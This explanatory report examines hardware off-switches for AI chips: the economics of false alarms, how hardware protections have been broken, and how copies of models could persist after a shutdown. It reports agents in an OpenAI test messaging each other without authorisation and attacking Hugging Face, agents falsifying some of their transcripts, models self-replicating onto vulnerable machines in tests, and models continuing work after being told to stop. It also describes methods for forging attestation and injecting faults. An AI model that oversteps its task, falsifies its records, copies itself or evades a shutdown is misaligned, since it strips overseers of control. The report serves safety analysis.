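This doesn't always make automatic shutdown a mistake. Let *C* be the cost of stopping harmless work and *L* the harm prevented by stopping a real incident. Stopping is worthwhile on average if

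*PL* > (1 − *P*)*C*.

In the example, *L* has to be about 1,000 times *C*. Preventing a mass-casualty attack could easily justify 1,000 interrupted conversations. The case for using the switch is weaker if the false alarms shut down a hospital's systems or if the real incidents are minor frauds.

Throttling reduces *C*, because a user with a slow model can still do some work. But someone still has to investigate each alarm, and at ten minutes each, the 100,000 false alarms would take about 16,700 hours to check, or 168 hours for each incident detected. Meanwhile, a real attack would continue at a lower speed.

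The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on where the monitor is used. If one session in 100 were a real incident, about 91% of the same monitor's alarms would be true. A monitor may therefore work much better on a risky internal test than on a public chatbot. But measured false-alarm rates are scarce. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study that reported them for detecting training from power use, and Gargiulo and Kulp's later measurements come from a single chip.

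### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack came from a risky internal test of this kind, in which OpenAI measured how well its models could exploit software flaws. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages without authorisation, and about 700 joined the attack. With that many agents involved, a good monitor might have raised enough correct alarms for them not to be lost among the false ones.

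OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives this timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the test and advise that they don't need to stop it. |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have compromised an internal service. They take it offline and rebuild it. |
| 7 July | The cyber tests resume. |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face. |
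| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| 19 July | A new alert arrives at 12:03 UTC. Staff begin stopping the test at 17:37. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that links its agents to the attack. |

OpenAI could have stopped the machines on any of those days. A switch in the chips would have made no difference unless someone decided to use it. The June alert was real, and staff had found the agents' improvised message board, but they judged that the test could continue. OpenAI now says that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

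OpenAI made the final connection partly through Hugging Face, the victim. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had blamed an autonomous AI agent without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI. Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* recounts that OpenAI later asked for help cancelling some stolen Hugging Face credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. The two companies realised they were investigating the same incident, and OpenAI (2026) announced it on 21 July.

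The chip measurements described above would probably have looked normal. OpenAI had chosen the models, started the test and supplied the machines. The work was ordinary use of a model, so a training detector would not have flagged it. The accelerators generated the text of the agents' commands, but other computers ran them. A monitor would have had to understand the text or watch the network to notice the attack.

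OpenAI has since expanded a system in which AI models review the agents' written reasoning and actions. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This resembles a dead-man's switch because the default is to stop when there is doubt. OpenAI is also working on ending tests automatically when nobody answers the page.

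OpenAI claims that this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since METR found agents whose written reasoning acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. But OpenAI made the claim after the event, and METR's investigation did not cover the company's detection process or its planned remedies. The claim also does not establish how often the system would interrupt harmless work.

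Written records can be inaccurate and hard to review. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. There was also too much material for people to read, with more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

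Hardware might have helped more after the decision to stop. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that every job using the main model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running. If each chip had reported the hashes of its loaded weights, the staff could have searched for every copy. Each saved version has a different hash, so OpenAI would also have needed a complete list of the versions it had made.

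## Has tamper-resistant hardware withstood attack?

Tamper-resistant hardware has often failed against attackers with physical access to the device. Since 2018, researchers have broken the read-only boot code of iPhones, the Nintendo Switch and the Xbox One. They have also forged the reports used to verify what protected servers are running, and unlocked a card that NVIDIA had restricted to cryptocurrency mining. Some of these protections lasted many years, and most of the attacks have to be repeated on every device. But manufacturers could repair few of the devices they had already sold.

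### Read-only code can still be wrong

In September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an attack on the boot code of Apple's A5 to A11 chips. MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019) reported that it affected hundreds of millions of devices. Malwarebytes' *New iOS exploit checkm8 allows permanent compromise of iPhones* (2019) explained on the day the attack came out that it exploited a flaw in the code in read-only memory and left the memory intact. axi0mX had called the attack "permanent", which could be misread as meaning that it rewrote the memory.

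Neither an attacker nor the manufacturer can change read-only code once the chip is made, so any mistake in the code stays there for as long as the chip is in use.

The table lists the main public cases. The times run from the first sale of the product to the publication of the attack.

| Protection | Who broke it | How long it had stood | Physical possession needed? | Repair for devices already sold? |
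|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot code of the Nintendo Switch (Tegra X1 chip) | Console hackers, 2018 | About 1 year | Yes | No |
| Boot code of iPhones with A5 to A11 chips | axi0mX, 2019 | 2 to 8 years | Yes | No |
| Boot code of iPhones with A12 and A13 chips | Paradigm Shift, a security firm, 2026 | 7 to 8 years | Yes | No |
| Boot code of early Xbox One consoles | Markus Gaasedelen, 2026 | About 12 years | Yes | No |
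| Intel's and AMD's protected execution on recent servers | A team led from Georgia Tech, 2025 | About 2 years for the Intel chips | Yes | None planned |
| Limits on NVIDIA's CMP 170HX mining card | Jon Pry, then a researcher known as Kate, 2026 | 5 years | No for Pry's attack, yes for Kate's | Little that NVIDIA can do about Kate's |

Some of these protections may have failed earlier, since an attacker can keep a discovery secret. The table also leaves out hardware that nobody has publicly broken. Mascellino (2026), in *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*, reports that Apple's A14 and later chips appear to resist the 2026 iPhone attack because their boot code has the correct value for a setting that is wrong in the older chips.

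The iPhone attacks have limits too. Schneier notes in *New Unpatchable iPhone Exploit Allows Jailbreaking* that attackers can't run checkm8 remotely and that its effect lasts only until the phone restarts. The 2026 attack, usbliter8, doesn't directly compromise the Secure Enclave, a separate part of the chip that protects keys. A second root of trust can therefore survive the failure of the first, although Mascellino adds that control of the boot code can enable wider attacks.

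### What an unpatchable flaw costs

Apple will release software updates for the iPhone 11, which has an A13 chip, for at least another year, according to Sims in *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years*. None of those updates can correct the boot code, so the only real fix is a newer phone. Nintendo had the same problem with the Switch, whose flaw nobody could patch without changing the chip, according to SlashGear's *iOS checkm8 Exploit Promises Unpatchable Jailbreaks With Some Caveats*.

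Apple can act much faster when the flaws are in software. In October 2026, the security firm Calif showed that it could take full control of an iPhone 18 Pro despite a new hardware protection for the phone's memory. Apple fixed most of the flaws involved ten days after a public demonstration, according to iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* (2026).

Replacing AI accelerators would be much more expensive. If a million $20,000 chips had a faulty licence check, replacing them would cost $20 billion. The authority could stop issuing licences to the faulty chips, but that wouldn't stop owners from using them if the fault let the chips run without a licence.

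A leaked key in permanent memory can cause the same problem even when the code is correct. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* describes an alleged leak of secret keys that Sony burned into the console's processor. Sony can put new keys in future consoles but can't change the keys in those it has already sold. Petrie's off-switch avoids this particular risk by storing only a public key on the chip.

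The matching private key can still leak from wherever its owner keeps it. In 2023, a data breach at the computer maker MSI exposed keys used for secure boot on more than 100 of its products. If the chip's public key is in mask ROM, nobody can replace it after such a theft. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key would unlock only one batch.

### Attacks on the circuit itself

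Microsoft took unusual care to secure the Xbox One. Its boot memory held only about 19 kilobytes of executable code, which engineers reviewed heavily. The console also checked two kinds of signature, isolated parts of its memory and added random delays to make attacks harder to time. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* describes how Gaasedelen eventually broke it by briefly disturbing its power supply. This is a form of fault injection, which means causing errors in a chip by physically interfering with it.

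The attack needed two mistakes in a row, and each disturbance worked about 1% of the time. The chance that both worked was therefore

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000. Finding the right settings took millions of automated trials. Once both disturbances worked, Gaasedelen could run unsigned code and bypass every later check. Careful review of the boot code couldn't have prevented this, because the attack made the processor depart from the code.

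### NVIDIA's limits on mining

NVIDIA's restrictions on cryptocurrency mining are an unusually close commercial precedent for limiting what an AI chip may do. In 2021, when demand from miners had made gaming cards scarce, NVIDIA added a limiter to its RTX 3060 gaming card that slowed it down during mining. Within weeks, the company accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit. By 2022, mining software had also bypassed later versions of the limiter. Secure boot would not have prevented the first failure, because the driver came from NVIDIA.

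The company also sold the CMP 170HX for mining only. Hackaday (2024) describes it as a heavily restricted version of the A100 with the same chip. Fuses and firmware hid most of its memory and disabled many of its cores. KOCPC, a technology site, reports that they also cut one common kind of arithmetic to about 2% of the A100's speed.

In June 2026, Jon Pry of Arizona State University published a flaw in the chip's security processor. According to KOCPC, his team used it to remove the limits on computing, memory and data transfer with software alone, without NVIDIA's signing keys. Later that year, Kate used fault injection to write fuses that NVIDIA had locked. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* reports that she raised the usable memory from 8 GB to as much as 80 GB.

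The unlocked card is not a full substitute for an A100. Its high-speed link to other cards doesn't fully work, which matters for training large models, and the claim that it is faster is based on one benchmark. Unlocking a card took Kate between 1 and 48 hours, and a mistake could be permanent.

Her attack also exposed a flaw in how NVIDIA used the fuses. Nobody can restore a blown fuse, so blowing one should only make a chip more restricted, but on this chip blowing more fuses could relax the restrictions. Petrie's licence counter works in the safer direction, because each burned antifuse marks another licence as used. But burning one requires a high voltage from outside the security block, and Petrie notes that an attacker might be able to disable that source. The chip might then fail to record a used licence.

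### Forged reports from protected servers

In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on the processors used for confidential computing, which means running programs in a protected area with attestation. The servers' memory encryption turns the same data into the same scrambled text each time (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*, 2026). The researchers placed a device between the processor and its memory, recorded these repetitions and used them to recover a secret key that an Intel processor uses to sign its reports.

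Chuang and colleagues built the equipment for their attack for less than $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attack worked on machines that Intel's service rated as fully up to date. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack came weeks after two others.

The researchers defeated an NVIDIA GPU's attestation without extracting a key from the GPU, because its protected mode also depends on the main processor, whose reports they could now forge. They took a genuine GPU report from another computer, presented it as their own and ran their programs without protection. An AI company with this ability could claim to be running an approved model in a protected server while it ran a different one, by presenting a report that had the correct hash but described another machine.

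Intel told the researchers that it could not fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation because its protection was never meant to stop physical attacks. AMD's position is reasonable if a trustworthy company guards the building, but it leaves a serious gap if the hardware is meant to constrain the company that owns the building.

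The equipment soon became cheaper and easier to hide. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small board with $159 of parts, not counting labour or research. Someone with physical access to a server can install it in minutes, and the rest of the attack runs from software. The board makes the server lose selected updates to its memory. On Intel's system, the researchers used this to make a machine with a hidden backdoor pass attestation as a trusted one.

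Attackers don't always need physical access. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that lets the operator of an AMD server forge attestation reports with software alone. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the attack worked every time. AMD could respond with firmware updates, but it could not have fixed a flaw in read-only code that way.

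Some users of confidential computing now check that a server is in a known secure building or accept reports only from listed processors. Both measures help, but they rely on people to guard the hardware.

### What better designs might achieve

Designers can keep the root code very small to leave fewer places for mistakes. The Xbox One partly supports this approach, since its 19 kilobytes of code resisted attack for about 12 years. Petrie's security blocks would be simpler still, since they run no boot program. But even a small circuit can make an error when someone disturbs its power supply.

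Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification for every possible input, offers stronger assurance than review. El-Hadedy's proof for his accelerator gate is an example, but such a proof holds only if its assumptions are true. The usbliter8 attack combined a fault in a Synopsys USB controller with a bad setting in Apple's boot code. A proof that covered Apple's code and assumed a correct controller could have missed it. Such proofs also normally assume that the circuits behave as designed, and fault injection makes that assumption false.

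Redundancy deals with fault injection more directly. If an attacker had to cause ten independent errors instead of two, each with a 1% chance, the chance of success would be

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰.

At one attempt per second, this would take about 3 trillion years on average. Petrie proposes thousands of blocks, but they may share a power supply, so one disturbance might affect many at once. Petrie would make each block check its licence at a random time, and add detectors that cancel the remaining allowance when someone tampers with the voltage. The designers would also have to make sure every route through the chip passes through several blocks. Otherwise, an attacker could rewrite a program to use only the unguarded parts.

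Another defence is an enclosure that erases its keys when someone opens it. For example, a fine mesh of wires can surround the chip, with a sensor that triggers the erasure if anyone cuts a wire. This works only if the erasing circuit can still operate. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* describes an attack that lowers a chip's voltage so quickly that its circuits freeze while its memory keeps its contents. An erasing circuit on the same chip would presumably freeze too.

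Erasing keys also works only if the chip holds a secret, and the chip in Petrie's main design holds none, so an enclosure around it would have to destroy something else the chip needs to run. To stop an attack like TEE.fail, the enclosure would also have to cover the connection between the processor and its memory.

Inspection addresses the risk that someone adds a hidden bypass during design or manufacture. Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips. Let *q* be the share of chips with an alteration and *n* the number inspected. If the inspectors recognise every alteration they see, the chance of finding at least one is

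1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If 1% of chips were altered, inspecting a sample of 300 would find at least one about 95% of the time. If 0.1% were altered, the chance would fall to about 26%. This inspection finds chips that differ from the approved design, so it wouldn't find a flaw in the design itself, like those in the iPhone boot code.

### A billion-dollar project and a state

The secret project in Petrie's threat model has a budget of a billion dollars. If it spent all of that on unlocking 10,000 chips, it could spend $100,000 on each, about five times the second-hand price TechRadar gives for an A100. Making an attack cost a few thousand dollars per chip would therefore not be enough to deter it.

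Slow manual work wouldn't be enough either. If the project's attack took an average of 24 hours per chip, the middle of Kate's range, ten thousand chips would take 240,000 hours. With 100 workbenches running day and night, that would be 100 days.

Petrie proposes designing each chip so that an attacker would have to make thousands of precise changes to it. Attackers can edit circuits with a focused ion beam, but most common ion-beam tools can't edit the smallest features of advanced AI chips. Placing the security circuits right beside the ones that do useful work would make each edit riskier. A few protected blocks could also go inside the stack of memory chips, where they would be harder to reach.

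A state is a harder opponent because it can attack openly and may have people inside the companies that design or make the chips. It may also know unpublished weaknesses in common cryptographic methods. Petrie therefore relies on independent inspections and his mixture of block designs. The inspections would have to cover chip design, manufacturing and key installation.

Engineers have already built many of the components, including compact signature checkers, random number generators and voltage detectors. But Petrie reports no prototype that combines them, so the combination is untested. Nobody knows whether thousands of blocks would survive a disturbance to a shared power supply, or whether a skilled team could edit them without damaging the chip. Nor has anyone shown that inspectors would notice a small bypass among 80 billion transistors. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible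 AI Development* lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge for the whole field.

### How the effort compares with fine-tuning

Breaking hardware usually takes more skill than fine-tuning a model, and the attacker usually needs physical access to the device, but cost is less of an obstacle than it might seem.

| Attack | Access | Known cost or effort | Does one success carry over? |
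|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning away a model's refusals | The weights or a fine-tuning service | Less than $0.20 and ten examples in one case | Yes, anyone can copy altered open weights |
| usbliter8 on an iPhone | The phone | A small controller board and less than two seconds | The method works on other affected phones, one at a time |
| Fault injection on an Xbox One | The console | Millions of trials to find the settings | The method carries over, but each console needs its own attack |
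| TEE.fail | A server and control of its software | Less than $1,000 of equipment | Yes, one stolen key can sign forged reports for other machines |
| Fault injection on a CMP 170HX | The card | One to 48 hours per card | The method carries over, but each card needs separate tuning |

Most of the effort in attacking boot code goes into finding the flaw. MacSurfer's *New Checkm8 jailbreak released for all iOS devices* reports that axi0mX worked on checkm8 all year. Once someone publishes such an attack, later users need much less skill. The Hacker News' *Unpatchable 'usbliter8' Exploit Breaks Apple A12 and A13 SecureROM Boot Chain* (2026) reports that Paradigm Shift released a working exploit with its findings. Companies also package these methods for customers. Elcomsoft's *A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches* (2026) describes boot-code attacks as an important part of modern forensic work, and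 the company sells a toolkit for that work.

Fine-tuning needs no comparable discovery, since it uses the ordinary procedure for changing a model. Its results also spread more easily, because one person can remove the refusals from an open-weight model and upload it for a million others to download. A million locked chips would usually need a million separate attacks, even if each took only two seconds. TEE.fail is an exception because the attacker steals a key, which can be copied. If users learn of the theft, they can limit the damage by refusing reports signed with that key.

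AI may reduce the skill needed to attack hardware. Kate reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra designed the circuit board for her attack on the mining card. According to iTnews, Calif said that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview helped it build, in under a week, an attack on the memory protection of Apple's M5 chip. People with relevant expertise directed both attacks, so neither shows that a beginner could have done it.

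A model trying to escape its restrictions would have fewer options than these researchers. It couldn't solder a device to its server, although it might persuade or pay someone to do so. It could try a software attack without help. Pry's attack on the mining card and the Fabricked attack on AMD servers both used software, so a hardware lock needs protection from software attacks as well as physical tampering.

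## What keeps running after the chips are switched off?

Even if every chip with a built-in switch stopped as soon as the authority ordered it, the model would still exist as a file, and anyone with a copy could run it on a chip without the switch. Any AI accelerator now in commercial use would work, since none yet stops when a licence runs out. Software that relied on the model could also use another company's model, and any damage already done would remain.

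### Copies on other machines

Each running copy of a model has its own gate, so a model with *n* copies has stopped only if

*g*₁ = *g*₂ = … = *g*ₙ = 0.

For a copy on a chip without a switch, *g* is always 1. Someone has to find that copy and stop it another way.

Large developers have many copies to find. AI systems run in data centres around the world, with backup systems that preserve work through an outage (The Indian Express, 2026). If a model has 50 copies on chips without switches, and staff have an independent 99% chance of finding each one, the chance that they miss at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff at first missed one of the company's running versions.

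Switching off the chips doesn't erase stored copies of a model. A model with 27 billion weights, each stored in 2 bytes, takes up 54 GB, which fits on a memory stick.

For an open-weight model, nobody knows where all the copies are. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute put the gap between open models and the best closed ones in 2025 at four to eight months, depending on the test. The lower figure may understate the gap, because developers of open models may have tuned them more heavily for popular tests. Even so, a government that shut down the most capable closed model might gain less than a year before people could download something similar.

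### What hardware does an open model need?

The main requirement is enough memory to hold the weights. An H100 has 80 GB, which gives these minimum numbers of chips for one copy:

| Weights in the model | H100s needed at 2 bytes per weight | H100s needed at 1 byte per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 1 | 1 |
| 122 billion | 4 | 2 |
| 1 trillion | 25 | 13 |

The first two sizes are those of Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the third is an illustration. A working copy also needs memory for the text it is processing, so the trillion-weight model would probably need 16 chips, or two common eight-chip servers. The smallest model doesn't need a data-centre chip, because with its weights rounded to half a byte each it takes up 13.5 GB and fits on a gaming card with 24 GB of memory.

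These figures are for one copy, whereas a public service needs thousands of chips to answer its users. A switch that stopped most of the world's accelerators would therefore greatly reduce how much work AI systems could do and make training a large new model much harder, even if some copies kept running. Those copies would matter most if the danger came from a small amount of work that a few of them could do, such as designing a weapon.

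### How many chips have no switch?

The research organisation Epoch AI tracks sales of AI chips in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives a total of more than 15 million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the figure to January 2026 and lists Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei as the chip companies covered. The number of physical chips is different, because one new chip can equal several H100s.

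The total is probably much higher now. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that it tripled in 2025, and another year at that rate would bring it to about 45 million.

Ownership of computing power is fairly concentrated, which would help an authority that wanted to shut chips down by asking their owners. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it at the end of 2025. But the remaining 29% of the 15 million H100-equivalents is about 4.4 million, more than two and a half times the 1.7 million that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates OpenAI was using at the time. Epoch AI warns that its data doesn't capture every owner.

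Old chips stay useful for years. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's count of known clusters, lists 41,208 A100s, which NVIDIA introduced in 2020, and about 461,000 chips from the newer Hopper generation. Each A100 has enough memory for the 27-billion-weight model at 1 byte per weight, so these A100s could still run about 41,000 copies even if every chip sold from tomorrow had a perfect off switch.

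### Agents that change models

An AI agent consists of a model and a "harness", the ordinary program that sends requests to the model, carries out the commands it returns and keeps a record of the task. The harness can run on almost any computer. If one provider stops answering, the harness can send the same record to another provider's model, which reads it and continues the task.

Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA TODAY that a harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code, spread across several computers. He said his own could switch from OpenAI to Anthropic, then to other American companies and then to a Chinese model. He concluded that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that such an agent stopped.

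That conclusion seems too strong for most agents. A company normally knows where its own harness runs and can stop it. The replacement model may also refuse the task or be too weak to finish it. An agent would be much harder to stop if its harness were hidden and its fallback were an open-weight model with its refusals removed.

Many organisations aren't ready to stop even their own agents. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* cites a July 2026 Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, which found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60%. The company sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

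### Can models copy themselves?

In the cases so far, a person made the copies or set up the fallback. A model that could copy itself to new machines would be harder to shut down, because the number of copies could grow while people searched for them. Models have copied themselves to new machines in tests, but only to ones that researchers had made easy to attack.

AISI uses a set of tests called RepliBench to measure the separate skills an AI system would need to replicate itself. On 11 of its 20 tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves on a new machine and keeping access to it.

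AISI judged that these models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where they would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing. The tests are also simplified, so a model that fails them probably can't copy itself, but one that passes each test separately might still fail at the whole sequence. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* adds that AISI had no evidence yet of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves.

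Palisade Research, an American group, tested the whole sequence in May 2026. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) reports that each model had to break into a computer with planted flaws and start a working copy of a model there. The Qwen models installed themselves, while the closed models installed Qwen because they had no access to their own weights.

| Model that broke in | Model it installed | Success rate |
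|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 19% |

In a separate trial, the smaller Qwen model spread across computers in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single instruction. The researchers stopped it after three stages, while the last copy was still working.

The highest rate in the table is for Claude copying Qwen models, not itself. If Anthropic had cut Claude off, the copies left behind would have had Qwen's lower success rate. But the rate for Anthropic's best models had risen from 6% to 81% within a year, according to an outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

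Other experts told Live Science that size would hold back larger models. One weight file in the study was about 119 GB. Transferring it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 16 minutes, and a company that monitors its network might well notice. The most capable models also need far more hardware than a typical hacked computer has.

Whether copies would multiply depends on how many new ones each makes before someone removes it. Let *k* be the number of machines that a copy attacks and *p* the chance of success on each. On average, the number of copies grows if

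*kp* > 1.

At Qwen's 33%, four attempts per copy would be enough. If real machines were defended well enough to lower *p* to 1%, each copy would need more than 100 attempts. Better security reduces *p*, and finding copies quickly reduces *k*.

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published newer experiments concerning cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes, which often have poor security. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion weights could do the individual steps of self-replication but struggled to complete the sequence. GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and stronger models completed it in simplified tests with some security steps removed. A switch in data-centre accelerators would not affect a copy running on such devices.

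Anthropic expected small models to be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate, though it thought they would spread slowly. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the work interesting but said it had "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". His criticism is fair about the immediate danger, since nobody has shown a model spreading this way outside a test, but it is weaker against the forecast because the test results have improved quickly.

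### What could a government do about an AI that had spread?

Michael Vermeer of RAND thinks a single building could be easy to shut down, but he is much more pessimistic about a worldwide shutdown. His *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) considers what the United States could do quickly and alone against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting a data centre's power, but says these would probably be better whenever the targets are known.

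| Option | Cost or obstacle | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth to damage electronics | Widespread loss of power and communications, and a risk of nuclear retaliation | Highly uncertain, because buildings shield computers |
| Disrupt the routing of internet traffic | Severe economic harm, and a need to control most of the main networks, many of them abroad | Could contain the AI unless it found other routes |
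| Shut down the system that turns website names into numerical addresses | Severe economic harm, and a need to control 12 organisations, nine of them American | Most lookups would fail after a day, but an AI could use the numbers directly |
| Disconnect major internet exchanges and undersea cables | Thousands of people working at hundreds of sites | Would slow traffic but not stop it |
| Release programs that compete with the AI for computing power | The programs might also spread out of control | Speculative |
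| Release another AI to find and delete the first | The second AI might also escape control | Speculative, but more targeted |

The nuclear option relies on an electromagnetic pulse, which creates a sudden voltage in wires and circuits. At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, or 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, which could destroy a small device. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field tenfold, and the computers that matter most are likely to be in well-shielded buildings. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, which other nuclear powers could easily mistake for the start of a war.

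An internet shutdown would at best stop an AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. People would still have to remove every copy and organise that work without the internet. A complete physical shutdown looks impossible, because there are more than 1,000 exchanges and 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables might disrupt most traffic.

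Vermeer thinks AI tools for hunting down a rogue AI are relatively more likely to work. A hunting AI could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered devices. However, the hunting AI might need so much independence to win that people couldn't control it. Switching off every licensed chip would also disable the hunting AI, so an authority would have to keep some licences active.

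Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, and that governments should focus on prevention and agree on plans with other countries in advance. He mentions hardware-based options only as a subject for later work. Built-in switches could help most early on, while the AI still depends on data-centre chips.

### Damage that a shutdown can't reverse

Stopping a model prevents its next action but doesn't undo earlier ones. A stolen password works until someone changes it, and published data stays public. A program that an agent has installed on an ordinary server can keep running without an AI model. In July, Hugging Face had to cancel stolen credentials separately, which a switch in OpenAI's chips could not have done.

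The number of such actions may grow as agents get more authority. AISI examined more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI systems to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new tools increasingly let agents carry out transactions, including cryptocurrency transfers, instead of only reading data. If detection takes a week, an agent that makes 100 transfers a day will have made 700 before anyone uses the switch. Someone then has to trace each one, and the recipients may already have spent the money.

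### Harm from the shutdown itself

A sudden shutdown would also stop useful work. The Indian Express warns that it could disrupt power grids and financial systems, which are closely connected. The danger is greatest where staff rely on a model and no longer have another way to do the job. For example, if a hospital uses AI to decide which scans a doctor reads first, a shutdown might leave the most urgent scan in the middle of a long queue.

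A kill switch could also weaken security. Derek Bambauer, a colleague of Nguyen's, told USA TODAY that AI can help find and repair flaws in existing software, and a kill switch could remove this defence. That would be a particular problem if the shutdown was a response to an AI-driven cyberattack.

AISI has recorded the effects of a much less important outage, when the companion chatbot service CharacterAI failed one day in June. Posts in an online community of its users rose to more than 30 times their normal hourly rate. Many users described anxiety, restlessness or trouble sleeping. These were self-reports from people who chose to post, so they don't show how common such reactions were.

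Operators may hesitate to use a shutdown switch. Vermeer told USA TODAY that a company that shuts down a data centre may face legal claims and angry customers.

### Fallback arrangements

Organisations can reduce this harm by preparing for it. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security advised them in ITPro to list where they use AI models, which providers those uses depend on, and which data and systems are connected to them. They can then write a fallback plan for each essential process. Gary Barlet of Illumio, another security company, recommended having alternative models available.

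A second provider helps if the authority shuts down one company's model, but not if it stops all the accelerators in a region, since the second provider's chips would stop too. Hospitals, grid operators and banks would then need a fallback that uses no AI model, such as older software or trained staff with written procedures. They would also have to practise using it, because people lose skills they don't use.

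Another drawback of automatic switching between providers is that it lets a rogue agent survive a shutdown. A hospital could require a person to approve each switch, which would delay its recovery but stop an agent in its systems from changing models by itself.

The authority could also keep essential services running by renewing the licences for their chips while letting others expire. The exempt chips would be the obvious place to run a dangerous model, so they would need strict limits on what they could run, such as a requirement for signed weights.

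Governments also need plans for a shutdown. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants acted as senior US security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A working plan would have to specify which services go off last, how officials communicate if the internet is down, and who checks that a system is safe to restart.

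Good fallbacks also make a shutdown easier to justify. If an alarm has a 10% chance of being real, stopping the system is worthwhile on average only if the harm it would prevent is more than nine times the harm a needless shutdown would do. If a tested manual procedure reduced the harm of a needless shutdown by 90%, that threshold would fall to 0.9 times the original harm, and the authority could reasonably act on much weaker evidence.

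## Is training still needed if there is a hardware switch?

A hardware switch can stop a model that ignores an instruction to stop. But people have to decide to use it, and a badly trained model may mislead them or do harm before they act. Training can reduce both risks. Researchers have looked for ways to make a system accept shutdown since at least 2015, but they have no complete solution. In tests, some recent models have kept working after a clear request to stop.

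### Why a machine might resist shutdown

Most goals give a machine a reason to avoid shutdown, even if it has no fear of death. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats co-author Stuart Russell's example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it's dead.

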